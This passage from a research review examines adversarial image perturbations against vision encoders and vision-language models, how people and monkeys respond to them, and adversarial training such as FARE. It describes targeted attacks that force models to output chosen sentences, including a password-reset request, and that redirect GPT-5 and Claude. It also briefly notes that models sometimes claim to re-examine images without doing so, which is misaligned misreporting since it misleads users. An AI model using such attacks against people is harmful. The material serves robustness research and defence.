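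A second look could help in principle, but *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes claim to re-examine an image without doing so. Encoding a crop of the image would be a real second look, but M-Attack optimizes random crops to resemble the target, so many crops would probably produce the same mistake. Reasoning about whether someone has tampered with the image seems more promising, since models in the ETH Zurich study could pick out the manipulated picture when asked.

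### Easy pictures that models misread

Models also misread ordinary, unperturbed pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with an image. One asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four variants, and at least three of four people had to solve the question each group was based on. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

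The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classified the errors. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification, agreed on 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the errors to perception.

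Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with symbols. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered all four variants of a question correctly on four tries each. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, this rate fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for vision tasks. One would expect this if the needed detail is often missing or wrong before the reasoning starts. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90.2% on the vision tasks, however, so poor vision is not inevitable.

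People and models also differ in which tasks they do better on. On the initial questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematical tasks (76%), while models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical tasks. The models answered a smaller, filtered set, so only the order is comparable. Different models also tended to fail on the same images. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. This resembles the transfer of perturbations between models, but it is weaker evidence that the models share features, because they may have given different wrong answers.

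Two other tests found larger gaps. The best of eight models in *HumanSightBench* (2026) solved 65.6% of questions that people find easy, even with three tries. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) compared three people with six models at their highest reasoning effort, on tasks such as counting the regions in a picture. The people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 3.5%.

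None of these scores shows which component failed. If a model reports four mugs when there are five, its encoder may have merged two of them, or its language model may have miscounted.

### Pictures that CLIP confuses

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for encoder errors directly. They searched two large image collections for pairs that a CLIP encoder represents as nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 represents quite differently (below 0.6). They chose 150 such pairs and wrote questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

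People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. For models, a pair counted only if both answers were right, so guessing between two options would score 25%. Most of the models scored below that, and only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above it. A model that can't tell the two pictures apart will do worse than random guessing, because it will give the same answer for both and get one of them wrong.

The researchers sorted the differences into nine kinds, including orientation, number and viewpoint. Larger CLIP-style encoders with more training data improved on only two of them. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP use CLIP encoders, and their performance across the nine kinds correlated with CLIP's own at above 0.7.

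This is good evidence that encoder weaknesses limit these models, but it doesn't prove that the encoder lost the information. The search compared whole-image embeddings, whereas a vision-language model usually receives patch vectors, which may still differ between the two pictures. The pairs are also the reverse of adversarial examples, because differences that people notice barely change the encoder's embedding.

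### Information the language model does not use

In other cases the encoder has the information but the language model fails to use it. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) gave six visual tasks to models built from an unmodified encoder and a language model, then solved the same tasks using only the encoder's vectors. In the matching tasks, for example, the model must choose which of four lettered dots in one picture matches a dot in another. To solve this without the language model, they chose the lettered dot whose patch vector was most similar to that of the dot in the other picture. The table gives the results for a CLIP encoder.

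| Task | Encoder's vectors alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Match the art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Match a point across views or lighting | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Find the odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |
| Match the same part of two objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |

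In most comparisons, the complete model did about as well as it did with a blank image and gave a similar pattern of answers. The visual information still reached the language model, since vectors taken from most of its layers could be used to solve the tasks. Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder, the connecting network and the language model separately, with the same number of adjustable parameters each time. On most tasks, tuning the language model helped more than tuning either of the others.

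The encoder also sometimes failed. In the last row, its vectors did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. In the depth comparison in the first row, the encoder had an advantage over the complete model because it was paired with a small extra network trained to estimate distance. The models tested were small and used older language models, but Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL showed similar drops.

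Other studies support the main finding. For charts, *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that encoders represented the positions of data points well but that the language models used them poorly. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about the outlines of objects built up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then dropped steeply. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved the accuracy of several open models without training them, by highlighting the image regions that their deeper layers already attended to.

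A language model may also draw its answer from its training data. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on altered versions of classic visual illusions, and many gave the same answer as before, even when the evidence in the picture had changed.

Conversely, a language model can make up for a poor encoding. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted how much the image vectors of three CLIP-based models could draw on the rest of the picture. The language model largely recovered the lost performance. Whether an answer is right or wrong therefore doesn't prove whether the encoding was good or bad.

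### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

Researchers can also learn what an encoder ignores by searching for images that it can't distinguish from a given photograph. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) calls such images model metamers. The name comes from research on human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to people, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same yellow.

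The method starts from random noise x′ and adjusts its pixels to minimise

‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ / ‖a(x)‖,

where x is the photograph and a is the list of activations at a chosen stage of the network. Each stage computes its activations from the one before, so if two images match at one stage, they match at all later stages and receive the same label. This is a stricter requirement than membership of a large concept region, which only requires the network to be confident of the label.

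People then chose which of 16 categories each metamer belonged to. They could usually recognize metamers from early stages. They did little better than guessing on metamers from the last stages of all ten ordinary vision networks tested, though the networks still classified these as accurately as the photographs. Networks trained without labels or trained to rely less on texture gave similar results. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognize, but never as easy as photographs.

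These results are strong evidence that the networks and people don't categorize all inputs the same way. A metamer of a dog photograph contains everything that the late stage represents about the dog, yet people see no ears or snout in it. The network may use features that people don't, or it may detect ears in a way that certain kinds of noise can also trigger. The method doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Its starting point also favours images that look like noise. When the researchers pushed the search towards smoother images, people recognized more of the metamers, though still far fewer than the photographs.

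Many of these blind spots are specific to one network. Feather and colleagues found that people recognized a network's metamers best when other networks could recognize them too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that metamers became more recognizable when the search had to match several networks at once, much as averaging over many networks made perturbations easier to interpret. The computations that networks share therefore seem closer to human vision than those of any single network.

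According to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, CLIP encoders with adversarial training behave more like people in this respect, but some of the recognizable images researchers reconstructed from their embeddings were mirrored. A person would recognize the subject of a mirrored picture and could easily say which way it faced, one of the details CLIP-based models tended to miss.

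### What accurate descriptions of new scenes show

Models nevertheless describe new ordinary photographs accurately, which they could hardly do without sharing categories with people. A language model can write fluently about an elephant without an image, but it needs the image to know that a particular photograph shows an elephant standing beside a jeep. A request to describe an image gives no clue to what is in it, so the content has to come from the picture. This is why descriptions of unrelated photographs almost never matched in the control results of Jia and colleagues.

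Models that make the common errors on ordinary pictures also still apply many categories correctly. A model that counts five mugs instead of four still recognizes mugs, and one that gets a dog's direction wrong still recognizes a dog. This is good evidence that models and people share categories such as "mug" and "dog" on ordinary inputs. The evidence is weaker for categories such as "left of" and "behind", which models apply less reliably.

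The wording of a description is little evidence of what the model saw. The language model learned its words from text that people wrote, so it would describe pictures in human categories even if the encoder grouped them differently. Only the match between the description and the picture is informative, and some of that match may come from guessing from context. A language model that receives clear evidence of a rider and a racecourse can mention a horse even if the encoder conveys little about the horse itself. An accurate description of an elephant in a kitchen is therefore better evidence of visual recognition than an accurate description of an elephant on a savannah.

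Even the elephant in the kitchen would not show which features the encoder used. The encoder could have relied partly on patterns that people don't notice, as the ordinary classifiers of Ilyas and colleagues did. If people also responded to those patterns, even slightly, that would suggest that human vision and the model's have more in common than their descriptions of ordinary scenes can show.

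## How people respond to the same perturbations

People who look at an adversarial image of an elephant still call it an elephant, even when a classifier labels it "clock". The perturbation may nevertheless bias them towards "clock", but too weakly to outweigh the visible elephant. Experimenters have looked for such a bias by hurrying people until they make mistakes even on ordinary pictures, and by asking questions that the elephant doesn't help to answer.

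If the push exists and points the same way as in the networks, people and models probably respond to some of the same features.

### Pictures that appear for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people on three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds. A mask, which is a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns, then interrupted further processing, and participants pressed a button to choose one of the two categories. People sometimes misread even unaltered photographs at this speed, so a small influence can change the error rate. A brief view also leaves little time for feedback from later stages of the visual system to earlier ones, which makes human vision more like a network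 that passes information in only one direction.

The researchers computed each perturbation on ten image classifiers at once, with a budget of 32/255, twice that of most attacks on closed models. They added a layer before each classifier to blur the picture as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. This stopped the perturbation from relying on details that people couldn't see.

People made more errors on the perturbed pictures than on the originals, but any noise makes a picture harder to read. To control for this, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped version changes pixel values by the same amounts and has equally fine patterns, but it no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of two further classifiers on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the unflipped perturbations succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made fewer errors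 with the flipped version, by 4 to 9 percentage points according to a fuller analysis of the experiment that Veerabadran and colleagues published later.

The flipped control does not rule out that a perturbation lined up with a cat causes errors by breaking up the cat's outline, without suggesting a dog. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they perturbed a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog", at a slightly larger budget, and asked whether it was a cat or a dog. If the perturbation only damaged the picture, people would choose "dog" half the time. People chose the targeted category more than half the time for all three pairs, and most often for spiders and snakes. The effect was reliable when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

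Without a time limit, people generally named the original object, possibly because feedback within the visual system corrects initial errors. Alternatively, other perturbations might fool people even without a time limit, but methods that use these classifiers don't find them.

### Two versions of the same photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbation budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The scene could not guide their choice because it was the same in both versions, so even a very weak influence could affect the choice. Three experiments used this design, with 389, 396 and 389 participants. The perturbations came from an ensemble of six classifiers, and the search included random rotations, shifts and resizing.

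In the first of these experiments, people chose between two altered versions of a photograph of a cat. One version made the classifiers more confident of "cat" and the other made them less confident. People chose the first version 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance, but they may have preferred it because it looked sharper.

The second experiment started from photographs of other things. One version of each photograph contained a perturbation towards "cat", and the other contained the same perturbation mirrored left to right. This is a stricter control than turning it upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. People chose the unmirrored version 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. It also looked more distorted to them, but a separate test suggested that this wasn't why they chose it.

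The third experiment used two questions to deal with both problems. One version of a picture was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People chose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted picture would agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, scoring 50%. People again scored 5 to 7 points above chance. This is the best evidence of the three that people respond to the content of a perturbation and not just to its presence. The question is odd, since neither of two omelettes looks much like a cat, but confusion about it should make the answers more random without pushing them in the predicted direction.

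At the smallest budget, 2/255, people chose the predicted picture in 52% of trials. With roughly 9,000 judgements at each budget, chance would typically move that result by only about half a percentage point. A network not used to make the perturbations chose the predicted picture 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the budget, but even at 16/255 they seldom misclassified an individual perturbed picture. Across pictures, the effect on people correlated only weakly with the effect on a separate network, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29.

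People's preference for the unmirrored version suggests that the perturbation works partly by altering shapes already in the photograph. A faint cat that didn't depend on the photograph would look equally cat-like when mirrored.

### Perturbations from different kinds of network

A further experiment compared perturbations from two kinds of classifier. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across an image, somewhat as the early stages of animal vision do. Self-attention networks, which include the vision transformers in most vision-language models, let distant patches influence one another directly. Both kinds had been trained on the same images and were about equally accurate.

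People saw two perturbed versions of an image, one from each kind of network, with a perturbation size of 16/255, and chose the one that looked more like the target. They picked the version from the self-attention networks 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. That version's perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. The self-attention networks also relied slightly more on shape than on texture, as people do.

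This is weak evidence that the encoders in vision-language models are closer to human vision than older classifiers were. The direct choice lacked the two-question control, so some people may have favoured clearer edges whatever the target was. When Veerabadran and colleagues ran the two-question design separately for each kind of network, people agreed with the convolutional networks 51.5% of the time and with the self-attention networks 52.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

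The fact that both kinds had some effect is more informative. Self-attention networks are not built like the visual cortex, so similar structure is unlikely to explain why people's and networks' judgments shift in the same direction. The researchers think that people and networks have learned the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

### Guessing what a machine would answer

Another line of research began with images that look like nothing in particular but that a classifier labels with confidence. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given such images. AlexNet, for example, had labelled a golden blob a bagel. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments on five sets of images, some of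 which contained altered digits, photographs or objects, and concluded that people and machines give weight to similar features.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how the earlier paper measured agreement. That paper had reported that 88% of participants, choosing from 48 labels, agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. But a participant could qualify by agreeing on just two of the 48 images, and about 45% of blindfolded participants would have qualified too. Measured by the average rate of agreement, the effect is more modest.

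| Images | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | Eight images for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
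| Altered handwritten digits | Nine digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-generated objects with altered textures | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

All the averages are above chance, but Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour or simple shapes. They tested this with ten of the abstract patterns. One, which the network had labelled a volcano, contained a bright orange curve. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random. When the other three also matched the visible features (a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for the orange curve), agreement fell to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The network had been more than 99% confident when choosing from all 1,000 of its labels.

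People matched newly made static-like images to the networks' labels no better than chance. Another test used 20 images that nearly all of ten networks labelled the same way. When the alternative labels were well chosen, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than guessing would predict. Two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time. This is direct evidence that models can agree with each other without agreeing with people, at least on images of this kind.

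The 28.5% isn't a fair estimate of overall agreement either, because the experimenters picked the alternatives to be tempting. The two papers together suggest that people often notice something in the image that fits the network's label, but don't think it settles what the image shows. For example, an orange curve could be part of a volcano, but it could also be part of many other things.

Zhou and Firestone point out that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, whereas a classifier has to pick a label either way. This limitation is a weaker defence of a vision-language model, which could write that a panda's fur has a dog-like pattern but reports a dog instead.

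They also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in an image of a panda with a perturbation too faint to notice. They attributed this to the limits of the eye, which would make it a difference in eyesight, not concepts. The later experiments with two versions of a photograph show that very small changes can influence people, but they don't show that people see the object the changes were meant to make a model see.

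### Perturbations from robust networks

Perturbations affect people much more when they come from adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) generated the perturbations with four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with different amounts of adversarial training. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and chose among nine categories such as dog, bird and crab.

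The budget limited the overall length of the perturbation to 30, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel image, changes each value by about 20/255, somewhat more than the largest budget in the experiments with two versions. Random changes of the same length don't stop people from recognising objects, and two photographs in ImageNet are typically about 130 apart.

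Untargeted perturbations from a robust network changed about 90% of people's answers. Targeted ones made people choose the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Within the same size limit, perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people. Moving the picture directly towards a photograph of the target also had little effect, so the robust network's perturbations were more effective than a faint overlay. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second robust network.

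Whether these people were fooled is debatable. If most viewers see a bird in what was a picture of a dog, the perturbation has arguably turned it into a picture of a bird. Either way, the result shows that human categories can lie close together in pixel space, so a small distance between a model's categories is not by itself a sign that its concepts are unlike human ones.

The failure of the ordinary network seems to conflict with the results of Veerabadran and colleagues, who used mostly ordinary classifiers. But they combined six networks and used a test in which the original scene couldn't help, whereas the later study made each perturbation on a single network and let people answer with the original category. An effect of 2 percentage points would be very hard to detect in a nine-way choice with 119 participants. Combining networks may also matter, since Menn and colleagues found that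 averaging over many networks made perturbations recognisable.

Robust networks also classify some images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one answered "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while a person's answer matched the majority of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

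The figures near 50% look worse than they are, because each picture was designed to make two of the four classifiers disagree. A person always agrees with exactly one of the two, so the average over the four had to be 50%. One classifier could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these classifiers did not agree with people more often.

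These pictures are very different from ordinary photographs, and adversarial training gives a classifier no direct guidance on such images. Robust networks can therefore find changes that people respond to strongly but still classify many unusual images differently than people do.

### Neurons in monkeys

Experiments on monkeys can show whether small perturbations affect the visual system even when behaviour doesn't change. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, neural representations, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. They defined a site's sensitivity for an image x as

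max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ,

where r is the site's response, σ is how much its response normally varies between images, and the maximum covers all perturbations up to a given length.

The researchers could not compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so they used a robust network as a stand-in. Over six days, they repeatedly fitted the network to the recordings, used it to compute perturbations, and showed these to the monkey the next day. A better stand-in might have found more effective perturbations, so the measured effect is a lower bound.

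The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks. They responded even to perturbations of length 1, a change people barely notice and smaller than turning one pixel from black to white. At length 10, or about 7/255 per value if spread evenly, perturbed pictures from a site's least preferred category produced a stronger response than unaltered pictures from its most preferred category. The perturbed pictures usually didn't look like the most preferred category.

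Individual sites in the brain have something like adversarial images, but the experiment didn't test what the monkey recognised. Recognition depends on many neurons together, so an unusual response at one site may not affect it. The comparison with units in a robust network is fair, but it doesn't show that monkeys are as easy to mislead as those networks.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) later tested three monkeys in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They used nearly invisible perturbations to change the activity of chosen groups of sites while disturbing other activity much less. The network used to design the perturbations predicted the rank order of their effects fairly well but overestimated their size. It also predicted that no fixed pattern would work on every photograph. This fits the flipped and mirrored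 controls, in which a perturbation lost much of its effect when it no longer lined up with the picture.

Other evidence suggests that robust networks are not generally more like the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared networks with recordings from two visual areas in macaques, by correlating the evidence each system provides for a decision about an image. Nine robust networks had an average correlation of 0.27 with the brain, slightly lower than ordinary networks. Robust networks with similar training had a correlation of 0.69 with each other. They seem to have converged on a common solution that differs from the macaques' in many respects.

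### Recent tests with vision-language models

The experiments on people described so far used perturbations generated using image classifiers. More recent studies of vision-language models have mostly addressed other questions. Fazlija (2025) showed images from six attacks that change colours or use an image generator to 346 people, and found that none of the attacks was imperceptible. GPT-4o consistently detected the images from four of the six. However, people can detect a change without being swayed towards its target, just as they can notice grain in a picture without finding it any more cat-like.

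*Visual Persuasion* (2026) comes closer to testing people on the same perturbations. It optimised pictures to influence the choices of vision-language models and also had 154 people compare pictures. But it used natural-looking edits rather than small changes to pixel values, so people could respond to them for the same reasons they respond to ordinary pictures.

The two-question design would work well with the perturbations that redirect GPT-5 or Claude. Researchers could make two versions of a photograph, one perturbed towards a dog and the other towards a train, and ask people which looks more like a dog and which looks more like a train. They could then ask the models the same questions about the same pairs. Using the same test for both would make the comparison fairer, because it can detect a slight preference that would not change a model's description.

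### Direction and size

People and networks lean in the same direction, but by very different amounts. A simple model of the choice between two versions of a photograph shows what each fact can establish. Suppose that the perturbation contains a cat signal of strength s, that an observer gives it a weight w, and that the observer's judgement varies randomly with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing the predicted picture is then

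Φ(ws/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A score of 52% corresponds to ws/σ of about 0.05, and a score of 85.3% to about 1.05. By this measure the network's response at 2/255 was about 21 times as strong as people's.

A score reliably above 50% means that w is positive. This is good evidence for common features, because a pattern with no meaning for people would push them towards "cat" and "truck" equally often, whatever the question. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the score depends only on the ratio of w to σ. People might give the signal little weight, or they might give it a lot of weight but have trouble judging it because of tired eyes and a poor screen. Inattention would also pull their score towards 50%, though the researchers excluded participants who failed easy check questions.

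Noisy judgement is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from robust networks changed most people's answers, while equally large ones from an ordinary network had almost no effect under the same viewing conditions. People can evidently respond to changes of that size. The ordinary network's perturbations may have contained detail too fine for the eye, but Veerabadran and colleagues did not detect a strong increase in the effect on people when they added a layer that imitated the eye's blurring. Differences in weighting therefore seem more likely to explain much of the gap.

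Two observers can use the same features but weight them differently. If two shoppers both judge a banana's ripeness by colour and smell, a green banana painted yellow may fool the one who relies more on colour and only make the other hesitate briefly.

People may respond weakly to all the patterns in a perturbation, or they may respond to a few edges and not to the rest. Either could produce an average score slightly above 50%, but the second would mean that most of what influences the network has no effect on people. Researchers could distinguish the two by splitting perturbations into edges and texture, or coarse and fine detail, and testing each part on people and networks. If every part swayed people a little, in proportion to its effect on the networks, then people and networks would differ mainly in how much weight they give the same features. If one part accounted for nearly all the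 effect on people but little of the effect on networks, they would share only a small portion of their features.

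## What changes when models are trained to resist perturbations

If adversarial images exploit a defect in how a model computes features that people also use, training that removes the defect should barely change the model's descriptions of ordinary pictures. The model should also start to respond mainly to changes that people can see. If the model instead recognises things mostly by patterns that people can't see, training it to ignore those patterns should ruin its descriptions.

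Training a model to resist perturbations may replace its features instead of repairing them. So a good result would show that humanlike features are enough for the task, but not that the original model relied on them.

### Training on the worst perturbation

Adversarial training changes the parameters θ of a network f to solve

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{|δ_i| ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where x is an image, y its correct label and L the loss. The inner part is an attack, which looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the network to lower the loss on the perturbed image, which keeps its correct label. The attack takes only a few gradient steps, so it finds a strong perturbation but not necessarily the worst one.

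Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, adapted this to encoders without using labels. Their method, FARE, keeps a copy φ₀ of the original encoder and trains a new encoder φ to minimise the average of

max_{|δ_i| ≤ ε} ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖².

FARE trains a new encoder to give a perturbed image of a panda the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image. The new encoder can then replace the original in a vision-language model without further training. The training took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

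CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote for the same picture, and it can exceed 100. With the original CLIP encoder, LLaVA's captions scored 115.5 on ordinary photographs and 3.1 under attack at 4/255. With FARE, they scored 102.4 and 40.9. FARE takes little compute, which suggests that the original encoder already contained much of what a more robust one needs. But FARE made the encoder only partly robust, since the attack still removed more than half of the score.

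### Encoders trained on perturbed images from the web

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, from June 2026, tested encoders trained on perturbed images at a much larger scale. The researchers built versions of LLaVA around different encoders and trained each in the usual two stages, first connecting the encoder to the language model and then teaching the model to follow instructions.

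In some versions, they also perturbed the images in the second stage, using three gradient steps within a budget of 4/255. The perturbation raised the loss on the correct answer y_1, …, y_T to a question p,

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x + δ, p),

and the connecting network and language model then learned to lower it. The best versions kept the encoder fixed at this stage.

The tests used 500 images from each of six datasets, two for captions and four for questions. The table gives average caption scores and the percentage of questions answered correctly. The attacks were white-box, with a budget of 8/255.

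| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary CLIP, with perturbed images in the second stage | 54.8 | 0 | 36.6 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Classifier trained on perturbed ImageNet images | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| CLIP-style encoder trained on perturbed web images | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
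| The same, with perturbed images in the second stage | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The web-trained encoder is the same size as the ordinary CLIP encoder, so size does not explain its advantage. It lost only 4% of the caption score on unaltered images, which is good evidence that a model can lose most of its fragility and still describe ordinary scenes. However, reaching this level took large-scale training on perturbed images, because the small amount of fine-tuning that FARE does was not enough.

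Robust training seems to harm recognition of fine detail more than recognition of categories such as "dog". In the last version, accuracy on questions about printed text dropped from 42.9% to 36.3%, while accuracy on questions that need general knowledge dropped only from 56.3% to 52.7%. FARE did worse on text, at 31.0%. On questions about whether particular objects were in a picture, a score that penalizes both missed objects and false alarms fell from 86.4 with ordinary CLIP to 84.8 in the last version and 77.1 with FARE.

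The model's internal vectors also became more stable. The connecting network's output vectors for an attacked image and the original had a cosine similarity of 0.53 in the ordinary model and about 0.95 in the last version.

### Forcing a chosen sentence

The same study tested targeted attacks on 25 photographs, each with three target sentences, such as a request to reset a password. The attacks nearly always worked on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. FARE gave some protection at a perturbation limit of 4/255, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255. The versions with the web-trained encoder suppressed the attacks at both limits and still wrote good captions.

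*Robust-LLaVA* (2025), an earlier study, used the same three sentences. Its attacks on ordinary CLIP always succeeded, even at 2/255. On FARE they never succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255, and succeeded 12% of the time at 8/255. They never succeeded on a large robust encoder, whose caption score under attack at 8/255 was still 109.6. FARE may have done worse in the 2026 study because it was retrained for larger images.

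These are strong results against white-box attacks that ran for 10,000 steps. But 75 attempts per budget can't rule out a success rate of a few per cent. These attacks also tried to force a fixed sentence, while the attacks on GPT-5 and Claude made the models describe another scene. A robust encoder might resist one kind of attack better than the other.

### What robust encoders ignore

If ordinary CLIP uses both fragile and robust features, while a robust encoder uses mainly the robust ones, perturbations should transfer better from the robust encoder to CLIP than the other way round. The June 2026 study found this pattern. At 8/255, perturbations made on FARE lowered the CLIP version's caption score from about 126 to 45, while perturbations made on CLIP lowered the FARE version's score only from about 118 to 114. But FARE and CLIP are closely related, and perturbations from an unrelated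 robust encoder lowered the CLIP version's score only to 114, though this was still a larger effect than CLIP's perturbations had in the other direction.

A model can also be misled even when it has robust evidence available. *Robust-LLaVA* gave LLaVA both a robust encoder and an ordinary CLIP encoder. Compared with using the robust encoder alone, this raised the caption score on unaltered photographs from 110.4 to 125.9, but lowered the score under perturbations of 4/255 from 93.2 to 18.1. An ordinary encoder could therefore share many features with people and still be easy to fool.

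Robust training did not make the encoders more humanlike in every way. In the same study, ordinary CLIP gave the best captions for pictures with every kind of non-adversarial damage tested. FARE and a similar encoder lost more than half their performance on pictures with snow, frost, fog, blur or noise. People usually cope well with such pictures, so this is evidence against the idea that robust training simply restores human vision.

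### Why the gradients look like objects

When displayed as an image, the gradient of an ordinary network's score for "dog" looks like noise, but a robust network's gradient often shows the outline of the object. Researchers call gradients that show such outlines perceptually aligned.

A linear classifier shows why this might happen. Suppose that value i of an image is higher by m_i on average for cats, lower by m_i for dogs, and has weight w_i. Under the worst perturbation, the average score in favour of the correct class is

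Σ (w_i m_i − ε|w_i|).

A weight can raise this total only if |m_i| is greater than ε. The invisible cat pattern described earlier changed each value by 0.01, less than a third of a budget of 8/255, so any weight on it lowers the total. Adversarial training pushes such weights towards zero and keeps those on stronger contrasts, which people can also see. It probably affects deep networks in a similar way, although they are not linear.

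*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) gives a more general explanation. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible images, so most small changes to a photograph of a dog lead to images that no camera would produce. Some lead to other realistic images, such as a dog with a longer snout. If a network's output hardly reacts to the unrealistic changes, its gradient has to point mostly along the realistic ones, so the gradient looks like part of an object.

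They proved a version of this and found that it held for networks made robust in three ways. They also found that networks can be too robust, so making them more robust does not always bring their gradients closer to what people see.

This is good evidence that robust networks depend more on visible structure. It is consistent with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations from robust networks change what people see, and with the fact that these networks' concept regions have a smaller dimension. The evidence is weaker for ordinary networks, where many fragile features could hide the visible ones in the gradient.

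### Object-like gradients without robustness

A network can have object-like gradients and still be fragile. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that did not need adversarial training. The network receives several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise added to each. It makes predictions from several of its layers and combines them by a rule that limits the influence of any one layer. The idea is that an attack must then work on many views of the image at once.

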